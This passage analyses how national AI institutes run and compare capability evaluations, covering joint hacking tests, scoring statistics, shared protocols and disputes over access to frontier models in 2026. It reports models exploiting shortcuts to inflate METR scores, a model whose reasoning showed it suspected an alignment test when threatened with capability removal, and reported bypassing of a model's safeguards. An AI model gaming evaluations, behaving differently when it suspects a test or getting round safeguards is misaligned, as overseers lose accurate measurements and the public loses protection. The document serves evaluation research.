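For the hacking strand, the UK institute, the EU's AI Office and Australia ran two open-weight models, called E and F, on capture-the-flag tasks. They used 40 professional-level tasks from the Cybench benchmark and 79 easier ones from Intercode. The baseline was ten attempts at each task, with a limit of 2.5 million tokens (words or pieces of words) per attempt. The institutes then changed one setting at a time.

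The choice of tasks affected success rates far more than any setting did. In one set of baseline runs, Model E succeeded in about 68% of its attempts on Intercode and 11% on Cybench, and Model F in 57% and 8%. Telling the models to reason step by step made no significant difference. Neither did removing one of their tools, because the agents usually worked around the loss, for example by running system commands from inside a Python program. Without its Python tool, however, Model F used about 120 times as many tokens on Intercode, which the success rate does not reflect.

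Doubling the token limit to five million had almost no effect. Model E hit the lower limit in about 81% of its failed Cybench attempts, but it had usually been repeating itself, and more tokens only let it do so for longer. In the UK institute's 2026 study, a higher limit did make a difference, probably because newer agents make better use of extra tokens. An institute that set its token limit based on the 2025 exercise could therefore underestimate a model now.

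Repeated attempts mattered more. Model F solved 45 of the 79 Intercode tasks on some attempts but not others, and Model E did the same on 39. The uncertainty fell over the first five attempts and then levelled off. Singapore's results in the fraud strand came from single runs, so many of them might have changed on a second try.

The published findings on temperature contradict each other. In the detailed results, Model E did worse as the temperature rose and Model F was largely unaffected. The list of key findings reverses the two models, and UK AISI repeats that version on its website. The detailed version is probably correct, because three separate analyses support it and Model F had other settings that limited its randomness. Readers can't rerun the tests to check, because the institutes didn't name the models.

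Mistakes in the test environment may have distorted the scores more than most of the settings did. A keyword search found signs of technical faults in 40% of Model F's failed attempts and 13% of Model E's. Such a search can raise false alarms, and a better agent could have worked around many of the faults. But in one Intercode task, the testers' instructions gave a file's name as "encrypt.txt" when it was "encrypt.py", and this mistake caused four of ten attempts to fail.

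Reading the logs exposed the wrong file name. Comparing scores between institutes would not have exposed it, because all three could have run the same faulty task, got the same low score and taken their agreement as reassurance. Canada, Kenya and South Korea helped analyse the logs without running any of the hacking tests, so institutes that lack the computing power or access to run tests can still help check the results.

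### The missing Americans

The United States helped lead the pilot but does not appear among the participants in the second or third exercise. The reports give no reason. In the third, the institutes still used a version of Cybench written by the US center.

Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, argues that the American withdrawal from joint testing makes the Network's coordinating function "increasingly nominal". This seems too strong. The US center hosted the Network in San Diego in December 2025, and NIST said afterwards that it would keep advocating American interests in the Network's discussions. The other members ran their largest exercise without the US center. The Network has also completed some common guidance, *Best Practice* (International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, 2026).

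Rost has a stronger case on testing itself. Many of the leading developers are American, and the US center has agreements with some of them. In the pilot, the center's team scored highest on both tests that all three institutes reported, and on reading comprehension this was clearly because it had worked more on the prompt. Without the Americans, the later exercises could not show whether other institutes had caught up at writing prompts. The US can still help write a common method, but nobody knows whether its results match those of other institutes.

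### How close this comes to a comparison between laboratories

The first and smallest exercise was the best by the standards of a key comparison. Three named institutes measured the same thing and published their scores side by side, including one score that needed correcting. The later exercises covered much more, but mostly by dividing the work among institutes. This made sense for translation, since Canada had Telugu speakers and Kenya had Kiswahili speakers. But if Singapore had made a mistake when it ran the Telugu prompts, there would have been no second set of results to check against.

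None of the exercises had an agreed reference value. Metrologists often use the average of participants' results, and the institutes could have done the same for maths problems and hacking tasks. They would have to settle whose law and customs apply before setting a reference value for judgements about whether an answer is safe.

Anonymity made the results harder to check. Vij and colleagues name the two models they tested but don't say which scores belong to which model, and Seah and colleagues don't name theirs at all. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025) says the aim was to improve testing methods, not to rank models. That is a fair reason not to publish a ranking, but a less convincing reason to withhold the models' names in the hacking strand, where both models were open-weight and any institute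 could have repeated the tests if it had known which ones to download.

The exercises went well as a trial of cooperation. Public bodies on five continents agreed on tasks, translated them, marked thousands of answers and published many of their own errors. Kenya, which has far less computing power than Britain, contributed new tasks, human marking and log analysis. But a few members did most of the work of running the tests. Singapore did most of that work for the two multilingual tests, and only three members ran the hacking tasks.

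The joint tests were also much easier than frontier testing. The institutes used mostly public tasks and, with few exceptions, models that anyone could download. No developer had to trust nine governments with an unreleased model or a version without safeguards, and no institute had to share its most sensitive tasks. The exercises didn't cover biological or chemical weapons. Even the hacking results are weak evidence about dangerous models, since the better of the two models failed about nine in ten attempts at the professional-level tasks.

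The data for a proper comparison between the institutes may already exist. In the hacking strand, the UK institute, the AI Office and Australia ran baseline tests, with ten attempts at every task, to make sure their set-ups were consistent. The paper breaks the results down by model, benchmark and setting, but not by institute. If the three institutes kept their separate baseline scores, they could publish them with uncertainties and the names of the models, without asking any developer for access.

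## What a shared test protocol has to fix

Publishing those baseline scores would help only if readers could tell whether the three institutes had run the same test. Two institutes can get different scores for the same model because they used different model versions, safeguards, tasks, elicitation methods, tools, token and time budgets, numbers of runs, scoring rules, treatments of failed runs, or ways of calculating uncertainty. A shared protocol has to specify all of these, or at least require each institute to report what it did.

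### The model and the tasks

Two institutes testing a model of the same name may not be testing quite the same thing. Companies that host an open-weight model sometimes store its parameters at lower precision to save money, or limit how much text it can take in. The July 2026 guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns that a model's capabilities can differ materially between hosts. It tells evaluators to record the host as well as the version, and to check early results against the developer's published scores to catch faults.

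Checking a score against the developer's is sensible, but if an evaluator keeps debugging until the two match, the match is weak evidence that the developer was right. Unlike an institute in a key comparison, the evaluator has seen the answer in advance.

Safeguards can lower a capability score, because a refusal usually counts as a failure. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) recommends that reports state how many results refusals affected. That count misses some of the effect, since a model may also give a vague answer without refusing. Two institutes should not expect their scores to match if one tests a "helpful only" version of a model and the other tests the public version.

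The choice of tasks can matter even more, as it did in the joint hacking tests. Even with the same benchmark, one institute may have corrected faulty answers that the other still uses. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) describes such faults in τ-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks. When only tasks with verified answers were counted, almost all the agents tested predicted their own successes better than results on the full benchmark had indicated. The Network's guidance therefore recommends numbering each version of a test, so that readers can trace a score to the exact tasks and code that produced it.

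### Elicitation, tools and budget

In OpenAI's own hacking tests, GPT-5.5 did better when the scaffolding condensed the earlier part of a long session, so that the model kept the details it needed. An institute whose scaffolding lacked this feature would have underestimated the model without making any visible error.

The token limit can also have a large effect. OpenAI cites tests by the UK institute in which raising the limit from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance on simulated networks by up to 59%. Performance was still rising at the higher limit, so even the best score was a lower bound on what the model could do. Time limits can have the same effect. Institutes also need to match "reasoning effort", a setting on many models that controls how much they reason before answering.

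The effect of a token limit depends on which tools a model has. In the joint tests, one model used far more tokens without its Python tool, so it would probably have solved fewer tasks under a tight token limit.

OpenAI also suggests reporting the expected cost of each success. If a model breaks into a system on one attempt in twenty and each attempt costs $20, an attacker who can keep trying would pay about $400 on average to get in. Reporting only the 5% success rate could make the risk seem lower than it is.

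Two institutes should decide how much of this to hold constant based on what they want to find out. The Network's guidance says that marking should always be the same, but that prompts and settings may need to vary to discover a model's full ability, because a prompt that suits one model may not suit another. When institutes are compared, identical settings test whether both can carry out a procedure, while a free choice of settings tests whether both are good at eliciting a model's full ability. The 2024 pilot did some of each. A protocol could require one run with agreed settings and then another in which each institute does its best.

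OpenAI asks outside evaluators to include at least one run of its models through Codex, its own coding agent. This run would give evaluators a common baseline and make weak elicitation less likely. OpenAI also suggests using Codex as the fixed scaffolding for comparing different companies' models, which is harder to accept because scaffolding built by one developer may suit its own models best.

### Runs, scoring and failures

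The Princeton researchers tested 14 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in more than 500 benchmark runs, repeating each task five times. The same agent frequently got different results on the same task under the same conditions. Of two agents with the same average score, one might always fail the same tasks, which a developer can then work on, while the other fails unpredictably.

Once an institute repeats a test, it needs a rule for combining the attempts. Suppose a model has a 30% chance of solving each task on any attempt, and makes five attempts at each. Its average success rate is 30%. If at least one success in five counts as solving the task, its expected score is 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83%. If it must succeed in most of its attempts, the expected score is 16%. All three figures could come from the same logs, and each is reasonable for some purposes, since an attacker may need to succeed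 only once while a hospital needs software that works nearly every time.

The protocol also needs a rule for failed runs. If 20 of 200 runs crash and the model solves 90 of the other 180, its score is 45% if the institute counts crashes as failures and 50% if it leaves them out. Running the crashed tasks again could produce a third figure. Under the Network's guidance, evaluators should document such problems and decide whether to rerun the affected tasks, but the guidance has no rule for which option to choose.

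Cheating can distort scores even more than crashes do. METR, an independent evaluator, measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task, in human working time, that the model can complete at a set success rate. According to OpenAI, METR's first estimate for GPT-5.4 was about 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that the model had exploited shortcuts in some tasks, and discounting those successes cut the estimate to about 6 hours. Two institutes with identical logs could therefore publish figures that differ by a factor of two if only one checked them for shortcuts.

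A protocol cannot fully control whether a model suspects a test. Apollo Research, which evaluates models for deception, told GPT-5.5 that high scores might lead the developer to remove its abilities or block its release. The model still answered correctly almost every time, but in 52% of samples its written reasoning showed at least moderate signs that it suspected an alignment test, compared with none without the threat. If one institute's set-up looks more artificial than another's, the model might behave differently in each, even with the same tasks and budget.

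### Working out whether two scores disagree

Suppose two institutes test the same model. Institute A finds that it solves 120 of 200 tasks, and institute B finds that it solves 100. If the model solves a share p of n tasks, the standard uncertainty is

u = √(p(1 − p)/n)

For A, p is 0.60 and u is 0.035. For B, p is 0.50 and u is also about 0.035. Doubling these gives expanded uncertainties of 0.069 and 0.071. The ratio that metrologists use to compare two laboratories is then

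E_n = (0.60 − 0.50) / √(0.069² + 0.071²) = 1.01

Anything above 1 counts as disagreement, so this is barely one.

The calculation assumes that each institute drew its own random sample of tasks, so B may simply have drawn a harder set. If both used the same 200 tasks, that explanation is no longer available, and the institutes can compare their results task by task:

| | B: solved | B: not solved | Total |
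|---|---|---|---|
| A: solved | 95 | 25 | 120 |
| A: not solved | 5 | 75 | 80 |
| Total | 100 | 100 | 200 |

The institutes got the same result on 170 tasks, so the whole gap comes from the other 30. If a is the share of tasks solved only by A (0.125), b is the share solved only by B (0.025), and d is the gap (0.10), the standard uncertainty of the gap is

u(d) = √((a + b − d²)/n) = √(0.14/200) = 0.026

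The expanded uncertainty is 0.053, and the gap is about 1.9 times as large, so the same two scores as before now clearly disagree. Luck in individual runs would also produce some mismatches, but those should favour A about as often as B. Thirty tosses of a fair coin would split 25 to 5 or more unevenly only about one time in 3,000.

Canada's AI institute recommends confidence intervals for almost all evaluations. Its example, in *What information should AI evaluators share?* (published by ISED, the country's industry department), is a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly and has a 95% interval of 74% to 89%. If another model scores 87, the intervals overlap and there may be no reason to think either is better. The example is a useful warning against reading too much into small gaps, but overlap alone doesn't show that two results agree. A's and B's intervals also overlap, yet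 the task-by-task comparison shows a difference between them.

The number of scored tasks matters just as much. The Network's guidance suggests using 70% to 80% of the tasks for tuning prompts and 20% to 30% for the final score. If A and B scored only a quarter of their 200 tasks and got results in the same proportions, the gap would be 0.94 times its expanded uncertainty, so they would appear to agree. The guidance calls its percentages a rule of thumb and notes that the absolute number of tasks is usually what matters, so an institute with a small set should probably reserve a larger share for scoring.

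NIST's AI 800-3, a report on the statistics of evaluation, recommends more elaborate statistical models and tries them on 22 frontier models and three benchmarks. It finds that these statistical models often estimate uncertainty more precisely than current methods do. But even a perfect estimate covers only the test as the institute ran it.

Suppose A now adopts B's settings, and both institutes solve the same 100 tasks. E_n falls to zero, but their estimate of what the model can do has got worse, because A's earlier logs contain solutions to 25 tasks that both institutes now fail. Between them, the original runs solved 125 tasks, more than either institute solved alone. If none of those solutions involved cheating, the model can solve all 125 at least some of the time, and a third team with better scaffolding might find more. Poor elicitation usually lowers capability scores, so averaging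 two institutes' scores doesn't cancel out the error. For a government worried about what an attacker could do, the higher score, if supported by good logs, is usually more informative.

### What the current documents and tools settle

The Network's guidance mostly covers what evaluators should record. It recommends keeping full logs, including those of any model that grades the answers, and writing down which settings the evaluator tried and rejected. It doesn't set a standard token budget or number of runs, so A and B could both follow it fully and still get their different scores. They would, however, have the records to find out why.

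It also covers only automated tests that use existing benchmarks, mainly tests of capability. It excludes tests of safeguards, studies of how much a model helps people, tests that need expert assessors, and the interpretation of results. It leaves the special problems of testing agents to other documents, although it says many of its practices apply to those tests too. A frontier institute spends much of its effort on the work left out. The guidance also doesn't say whether cheaper versions of a test count as good practice, or what an evaluator should do first if it can't afford everything. Both questions matter to small institutes.

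Much of the guidance builds on NIST AI 800-2, a voluntary guide to automated benchmark tests by the US center. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced a draft in January 2026 and invited comments until the end of March. The draft covers choosing benchmarks, running them, and analysing and reporting the results. It also recommends that evaluators consider publishing results for individual tasks, the information that made the disagreement between A and B clear.

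The draft treats the number of runs as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty. Researchers at Princeton University want repeated runs to be a basic requirement, because a single run can't show how consistent an agent is. Their data support this, but five runs cost roughly five times as much as one, so requiring five could force an institute with little money to test far fewer models or tasks.

AEF-1 deals more with the conditions evaluators work under than with the test itself. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of independent evaluators, produced the standard in 2025 as *Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*. According to *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026), evaluators must be free to query the model with open-ended prompts, and ideally have access to its internals. They also need enough computing power for exploratory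 work, enough time, and control over their methods and how they present the results.

SecureBio, which tests models for biological risks and helped write AEF-1, has published an account of how it applies the standard. It asks developers for model versions without safety filters or safety training, and discloses which versions it received. It refuses any funding that depends on its findings. Developers see its reports before publication and may ask it to remove confidential business information, but they can't have results removed for being unfavourable.

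These conditions make it easier to believe that an evaluator reported honestly, but two evaluators that meet all of them may still use different prompts, budgets and scoring rules. Adan and colleagues also point out that organisations that already had the necessary resources did most of the drafting. An institute that can't get a developer to grant access fails the standard however good its methods are, and the standard gives it no way to get better access. Lowering the requirements would not help much, because an evaluator with poor access has weaker evidence.

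International standards bodies have produced more general documents. ISO/IEC (2024) published TS 25058, on how to evaluate the quality of AI systems, and has since marked it for revision. According to an AI Standards Hub description, apparently of an earlier draft, it sets no exact metrics or thresholds because these vary from system to system, and it leaves the details of testing to other standards. NIST has been preparing a "zero draft" of a broader standard for AI testing, which it intends to submit to a private-sector standards body. None of these documents yet gives two institutes a common procedure for measuring hacking ability.

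Institutes can fix more of the detail by using the same software. Inspect, from the UK institute, and Moonshot, from Singapore's AI Verify Foundation, are open-source programs that send tasks to a model, handle errors and log the results, and both include many public benchmarks. If two institutes use the same version of the program, tasks and settings, they can rule out many accidental differences, such as the one that lowered Singapore's first maths score in the pilot. But they still have to choose the prompts and budget, and a bug in a shared program would affect everyone who used it.

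Changing the testing software can itself change scores. When METR switched from its earlier software, Vivaria, to Inspect and expanded its set of tasks, it retested models under the new set-up instead of adding new scores to the old series. Institutes that switch to a common tool should expect to budget for and carry out similar retesting.

### Publishing a test without spoiling it

A and B could compare their results task by task only because both had the same 200 tasks. Anyone else who wants to repeat the test also needs those tasks, but publishing them could spoil the test or help criminals.

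ISED details the Canadian institute's case for openness with exceptions. Evaluators should publish the purpose of the test, the methods, the model's settings, the limits of the results and any conflicts of interest. What they withhold should depend on the audience. For a dangerous dataset, the public might get a description, an explanation of how its creators checked it, and some invented examples. Trusted bodies such as governments and the Network's members could see more. The developer may need the full details of a weakness to fix it.

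The Canadian institute also recommends keeping part of each test set private, even if the questions are harmless. If a model does much better on the published questions than on the private ones, it has probably seen the published ones or something like them. A small private portion would leave most of the test exposed, since developers can use published questions to generate many similar ones for training. The institute therefore thinks evaluators must withhold a large proportion to reduce this risk substantially, but it doesn't settle on a figure.

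This is a good policy for protecting tests, but countries outside the Network, including some with their own institutes, would often have to rely on a description of the test. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard for what developers' reports should disclose about chemical and biological evaluations. Better descriptions would help those countries judge a method, but would not let them repeat it. The Network's members have not agreed on how flexible a common report template should be, according to the AI Security Institute.

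Secrecy can also hinder comparisons between institutes. SecureBio keeps some tasks entirely to itself and gives only summary statistics for the rest, so that developers can't identify particular tasks and train for them. Summary statistics are enough only for the weaker calculation for A and B. Two institutes that already share a secret test could do the stronger calculation by exchanging a numbered list of passes and failures, which would contain no dangerous information.

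Another option is for the institute that holds the test questions to run the models itself. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* reports that NIST has launched a programme that runs models on data they have not seen before, starting with models that handle both images and text. This protects the questions, but only institutes that hold them can do the testing. Spreading a secret test to more countries therefore requires more copies, and each copy adds to the risk of a leak.

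### Testing whole systems

Most of these methods test a model, but the public mostly uses products built on models. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026) argues that evaluators should put more effort into testing the whole system, including its filters, data, tools and memory. A model that sometimes invents historical facts might invent a refund policy when used as a shop's chatbot. If the chatbot can also issue payments, it might refund the wrong customer. The shop can learn little about either problem from a general benchmark score.

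The Singaporean institute recommends testing a system through the same route its users take, with faithful copies of its tools but no connection to live services that the test might disrupt. If an agent must follow a fixed procedure, evaluators can check that it took the steps in the right order. If it can choose its own method, they should check the outcome, such as whether it updated the right file, because checking the steps would fail some agents that had done their job.

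There is often no obvious pass mark either. The institute suggests listing failures that are unacceptable however rarely they occur, and otherwise comparing the system with its previous version, similar products or people doing the same work.

Testing an AI system as deployed makes the results more useful to the organisation that runs it and less useful to anyone else. The Singapore AI Safety Institute acknowledges that such results are hard to compare between deployments and calls for shared reporting standards. A clinic in Nairobi and a bank in Singapore might use the same model with different data and filters, so neither could rely on the other's test results, though they could still share methods and testers. AI Verify Foundation's *Testing Real World GenAI Systems* describes a pilot that matched 17 organisations using generative AI with 16 specialist testing firms, from Singapore and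 eight other places.

System tests are easier to spread in one important respect, because the evaluator mainly needs the cooperation of the clinic or bank, which is often in the same country, and doesn't need early access to the underlying model. But passing such a test is weak evidence of how safe that model would be without the product's filters. A country that tested only local products would still need evidence from others on whether a new model could help someone design a weapon.

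## Which institutes have been given access to models

Only a few institutes have been able to supply such evidence. In November 2024 the British and American institutes published a joint test of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, followed a month later by a joint test of OpenAI's o1. They had access to both models before release and tested them on biology, hacking and software development. The UK institute has since evaluated more than 30 frontier models, according to CEPA.

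It did this through voluntary agreements, under which OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic and Google DeepMind share models with it before deployment. The American institute makes voluntary agreements too, but the US government now has other ways of seeing a model early. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) reports that an executive order of June 2026 created a standing process for government review of frontier models before release, and CEPA mentions a classified benchmarking process that began the same month. Foreign governments can use classified results only if Washington shares them.

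### Mythos and the export order of June 2026

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos in April 2026 and judged it too dangerous for general release. According to CEPA, the UK institute was the only non-American body to get access to assess the model's safety, and within a week it published a warning that Mythos could break into previously secure critical infrastructure.

Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes the next version, which came out on 9 June in two forms. Fable 5 had safeguards and was available to everyone. Mythos 5 was the same model with some of the safeguards lifted, for a small group of organisations that defend computer systems. Anthropic said that the US government, the UK institute and others had spent thousands of hours attacking the models before launch, and that none of them had found a universal jailbreak, meaning a single method that defeats all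 the safeguards (Quartz repeats the claim).

Three days later, on 12 June, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to provide either model to any foreign person, including foreigners living in the United States. Woodward and Rogoyski write that reports suggest somebody had bypassed the safeguards and exposed the model's hacking abilities. Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality at short notice, so it switched both models off for everybody.

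If those reports are right, the testers weren't necessarily careless, because a method that works for some hacking requests may not be universal. But two governments had tested the safeguards before launch, and one of them restricted the models within three days of release. Early access evidently doesn't guarantee that testers will find important weaknesses.

On 26 June a second letter exempted certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. Anthropic then restored the model to "a set of US organizations that operate and defend critical infrastructure", according to Constellation Research's *Anthropic says Mythos 5 gets approval for small set of select customers*. Fable 5 became available abroad again on 1 July, with tighter safeguards. It is unclear whether the UK institute counted as a trusted partner, or whether the order interrupted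 its work.

Woodward and Rogoyski report that, according to legal commentators, the order was the first use of export controls to restrict access to a running model, rather than shipments of chips or copies of a model's parameters. Until then, American law had generally not treated foreigners' remote use of US software as an export. Foreign institutes usually test closed models remotely, so they now need the US government's permission as well as the company's.

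*The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) relays a CNBC report that by July the administration was also deciding which organisations could use the most capable Anthropic and OpenAI models as ordinary customers, under a programme called Gold Eagle. The White House said participation was voluntary, but CNBC's sources disagreed.

### How Britain lost access and got it back

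Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without giving the UK institute access. Kelly (2026), citing the *Financial Times*, reports in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* that this was the first Anthropic model the institute had not tested before release. American testing organisations did get access. Anthropic's announcement said that only a set of US organisations could use the model for now, and that the company was working with the US government to widen access in the US and abroad "as quickly as possible".

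The Cabinet Office's public response was mild. *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026) quotes it as saying that the institute "continues to collaborate closely with industry partners, including Anthropic". That same week the institute had been testing GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on 3 September and rates as having a "critical" level of hacking capability.

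On 22 September Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies to keep new models from the UK institute until the US government had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). A British official confirmed the story to Bloomberg the next day. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) says the request covered the models released on 22 September and that this was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model.

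A senior administration official explained to Politico that the United States wanted to make sure its own systems were secure before companies shared the models with other countries. The official added that the developers were American and that this had been "our policy with every new frontier model", Stan reports. The policy makes some sense, because a government that learns of a model's hacking ability first can patch its own systems before more people know what the model can do. But if the American review lasts until a model's release, British testers can't find any weaknesses in time for the developer to fix them before launch.

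The UK institute's director, Henry de Zoete, publicly acknowledged that the institute had no access to Anthropic's model, while the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, privately lobbied the Americans. On 11 October the *Telegraph* reported that the US administration had reversed its decision and that the institute would again see unreleased models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. This account comes from Butcher's *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (2026). According to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), neither the companies nor President Trump's representatives immediately responded when Reuters asked about it.

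Britain does not seem to have promised to withhold criticism in return. Narayan was due to say in a speech the next day that frontier developers must improve their security and can't be left to regulate themselves.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that access was restored after 17 days, which is the time between the Politico and *Telegraph* reports. The gap was 40 days if counted from the release of Mythos 5.1, and it may have been longer, since nobody has reported when the institute received its next model.

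Testing had apparently resumed by November. Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 on the 9th, and *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on the model's safety documentation, lists a section on the UK institute's tests in its contents.

| Model | Released in 2026 | Did the UK institute test it before or around release? |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos | April (to selected organisations) | Yes |
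| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | 9 June | Yes |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 1 September | No |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September | Yes |
| Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Luna | 22 September | Reportedly not |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 9 November | Apparently yes |

A missed test of a Mythos model is hard to make up through the public interface. The institute could have tested Fable 5.1 like any other customer, but only with the safeguards on hacking and biology in place.

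### What other countries received

There seems to be no public account of a developer giving an unreleased frontier model to the institutes of Japan, South Korea or India, or to the EU's AI Office. It may still have happened, since companies and institutes can keep such tests private, and journalists noticed the gap in Britain's access mainly because Britain had been getting models regularly. The evidence is better for the first Mythos model, because CEPA reported that no other non-American body was asked to judge its safety.

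Some foreign organisations got Mythos for another purpose, to find and fix flaws in their own software. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports that Project Glasswing, the company's programme for this work, had earlier expanded to about 150 new organisations in more than fifteen countries. A bank or power company in the programme could learn a lot about the model's hacking ability, but it would have little reason to evaluate the model systematically and no duty to tell its government what it had found.

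Even this access can stop suddenly. After the June order, the French president warned that European governments couldn't build on models that somebody might switch off overnight, according to Woodward and Rogoyski. Similarly, an institute whose tests take several weeks could lose access before it finishes them.

### The EU's power to demand a model

Article 92 of the European Union's AI Act lets the AI Office evaluate a general-purpose model without relying only on the provider's voluntary cooperation. The Office may do this to check whether the provider is following the rules, if the documents it already has aren't enough, or to investigate systemic risks, which are roughly the large-scale dangers to health, safety or society that come from the most capable models. The Commission, to which the Office belongs, can request access through the provider's programming interface or by other technical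 means, including access to source code. It can also appoint independent experts to do the testing, so a laboratory with no agreements with AI companies could take part.

The request must give its legal basis, its reasons and a deadline. Under Article 101, a provider that refuses access risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The duties on providers of general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, but the Act delayed the Commission's enforcement powers until 2 August 2026.

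The Commission therefore had this power throughout the September dispute, but it does not appear to have announced any use of it. An unused power might still make companies more willing to cooperate, although there is no public evidence either way.

The Act also applies only to models that a provider places on the EU market. Mythos 5.1 went only to American organisations at first, so the AI Office would have had a weak claim to access. The office's power is better suited to examining a model that Europeans can already use than to getting one before release.

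American export controls could also conflict with the AI Office's right of access. If the Commerce Department again required a licence before any foreign person could use a certain model, and the AI Office then demanded access, the developer could comply and break American law, or refuse and risk a European fine. It could also avoid the conflict by keeping the model out of Europe, as Anthropic in effect did for a few weeks in June when it switched off Fable 5 everywhere. The right of access is weaker because a company can withdraw its model, and its home government can order it to do so.

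### Models that anyone can download

The institutes could download the open-weight models they tested in the joint exercises, so no company or government had to approve those tests. How much such tests reveal about the frontier depends on how far open models trail closed ones. In 2026, the AI Security Institute found that open models trailed by 4 to 7 months in hacking ability, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025.

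An average gap between models can hide a large difference in the most dangerous skills. On 23 July 2026 the British and American institutes published a joint assessment of Kimi K3, a model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI had released a week earlier. Woodward and Rogoyski summarise the results. One test used 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs code from web pages. Kimi K3 scored 32%, ahead of the previous best open model's 24%. But it never got the browser to run any code the attacker likes, which is the worst outcome. The most capable closed models did so on 20 of the 41 flaws on average.

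The institutes also tested the models in a simulated company network, where a complete attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. On average, Kimi K3 reached step 17 and the leading American models reached step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the attack once in ten attempts, while the strongest closed models completed it six or seven times in ten. Ten attempts are too few to give a precise success rate. The browser result is more convincing, because luck is very unlikely to explain zero against twenty.

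A government that had tested only Kimi K3 might have wrongly concluded that AI couldn't yet write the most serious kind of browser attack, when some closed models already could. But it would have learned that anyone with enough computing power would soon be able to run a model that sometimes breaks into a weakly defended network from start to finish, and that the model's safeguards didn't stop it from trying.

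The comparison with closed models also required privileged access, because the institutes ran the American models with their system-level safeguards disabled to measure their full capabilities. A country without such access could have repeated the Kimi K3 half of the study, but it would have had to take the closed models' scores on trust.

Testing Kimi K3 is also harder than "anyone can test it" suggests, because the model has 2.8 trillion parameters. Storing them at one byte each takes 2.8 terabytes, the full memory of 35 chips with 80 gigabytes each, and processing text takes more. An institute could rent the chips or pay a hosting company to run the model, but if it used a hosting company, it would have to check that the company hadn't altered the model.

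Access to new open models also depends on developers continuing to release them. Woodward and Rogoyski note that China could restrict its companies' future releases, for instance if somebody used a Chinese model to attack Chinese interests. Institutes could keep using the copies they already had, but those copies would become less informative as closed models improved.

### Assessors that the companies let in

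METR, an American nonprofit evaluator, got access to Mythos 5.1, but the UK institute did not. According to METR (2026), the agreement was unpaid and gave it ten business days of access through Anthropic's API, with the model's written reasoning visible. METR relied less on this access than on the model's scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire, and an interview with an Anthropic employee. It assessed whether the model could do AI research, so its work did not replace the UK institute's tests of hacking and biology.

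METR drafted a summary, which Anthropic could review and edit before METR approved it. This is a weaker guarantee of independence than SecureBio's rule that a developer can't have a result removed for being unfavourable, though METR did disclose the arrangement at the top of the page.

The same thing happened with the next model, at an earlier stage of its development. METR (2026) dates its observations on Mythos 5.2 to 23 September, nearly seven weeks before the release and one day before Politico reported the White House's request about British testers. METR, an American nonprofit, was therefore examining an early version of the model when the British government's institute had been shut out of new models or was about to be.

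Since then both companies have given outside assessors more access. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that six METR staff now had access similar to an employee's. Anthropic can't veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and can publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. Apollo gives this group a member outside the United States, since its headquarters are in London, but it is a private organisation with no obligation to report to the British government.

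The extra access lets assessors answer different questions. With access only to the programming interface and some information from Anthropic, METR could say that Mythos 5.2 was a substantial step up on tasks with checkable answers. Its November report on Anthropic used much more internal information to estimate how much AI was speeding up the company's own research, which an outside institute could not have learned by prompting a model. According to Mowshowitz, the estimate was about 1.9 times, and possibly as much as 3 times.

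Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help others speed up too. A foreign government reading the report therefore has to trust METR's judgement without seeing much of the evidence behind it. It might reasonably do so, since METR publicly said in November that Anthropic's own risk report had understated the acceleration, which an assessor trying to please its host would probably have left out.

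On 29 September, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump, promising to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. This arrangement will be further removed from testing by public bodies. As with Common Criteria, the maker of the product will choose and pay its examiner. Under Common Criteria, a national certifier also supervises the laboratory, but the accord does not even define the auditors' qualifications. It is unclear whether foreign governments will see the audits.

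In each of these arrangements, a company or the US government decides who examines the model and what the public may read. This doesn't make the findings wrong, but a country that builds a better institute still needs a company or the US government to agree before it gets this kind of access.

### Testing a model without holding a copy

Developers have good reason to worry about sharing copies of their models. Butcher reports that Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist at the UK institute, has said AI companies' security would not stop a hostile country from stealing their models. If the companies can't protect their own copies, they are unlikely to want to send more to a dozen governments. Testers also want to keep their questions secret.

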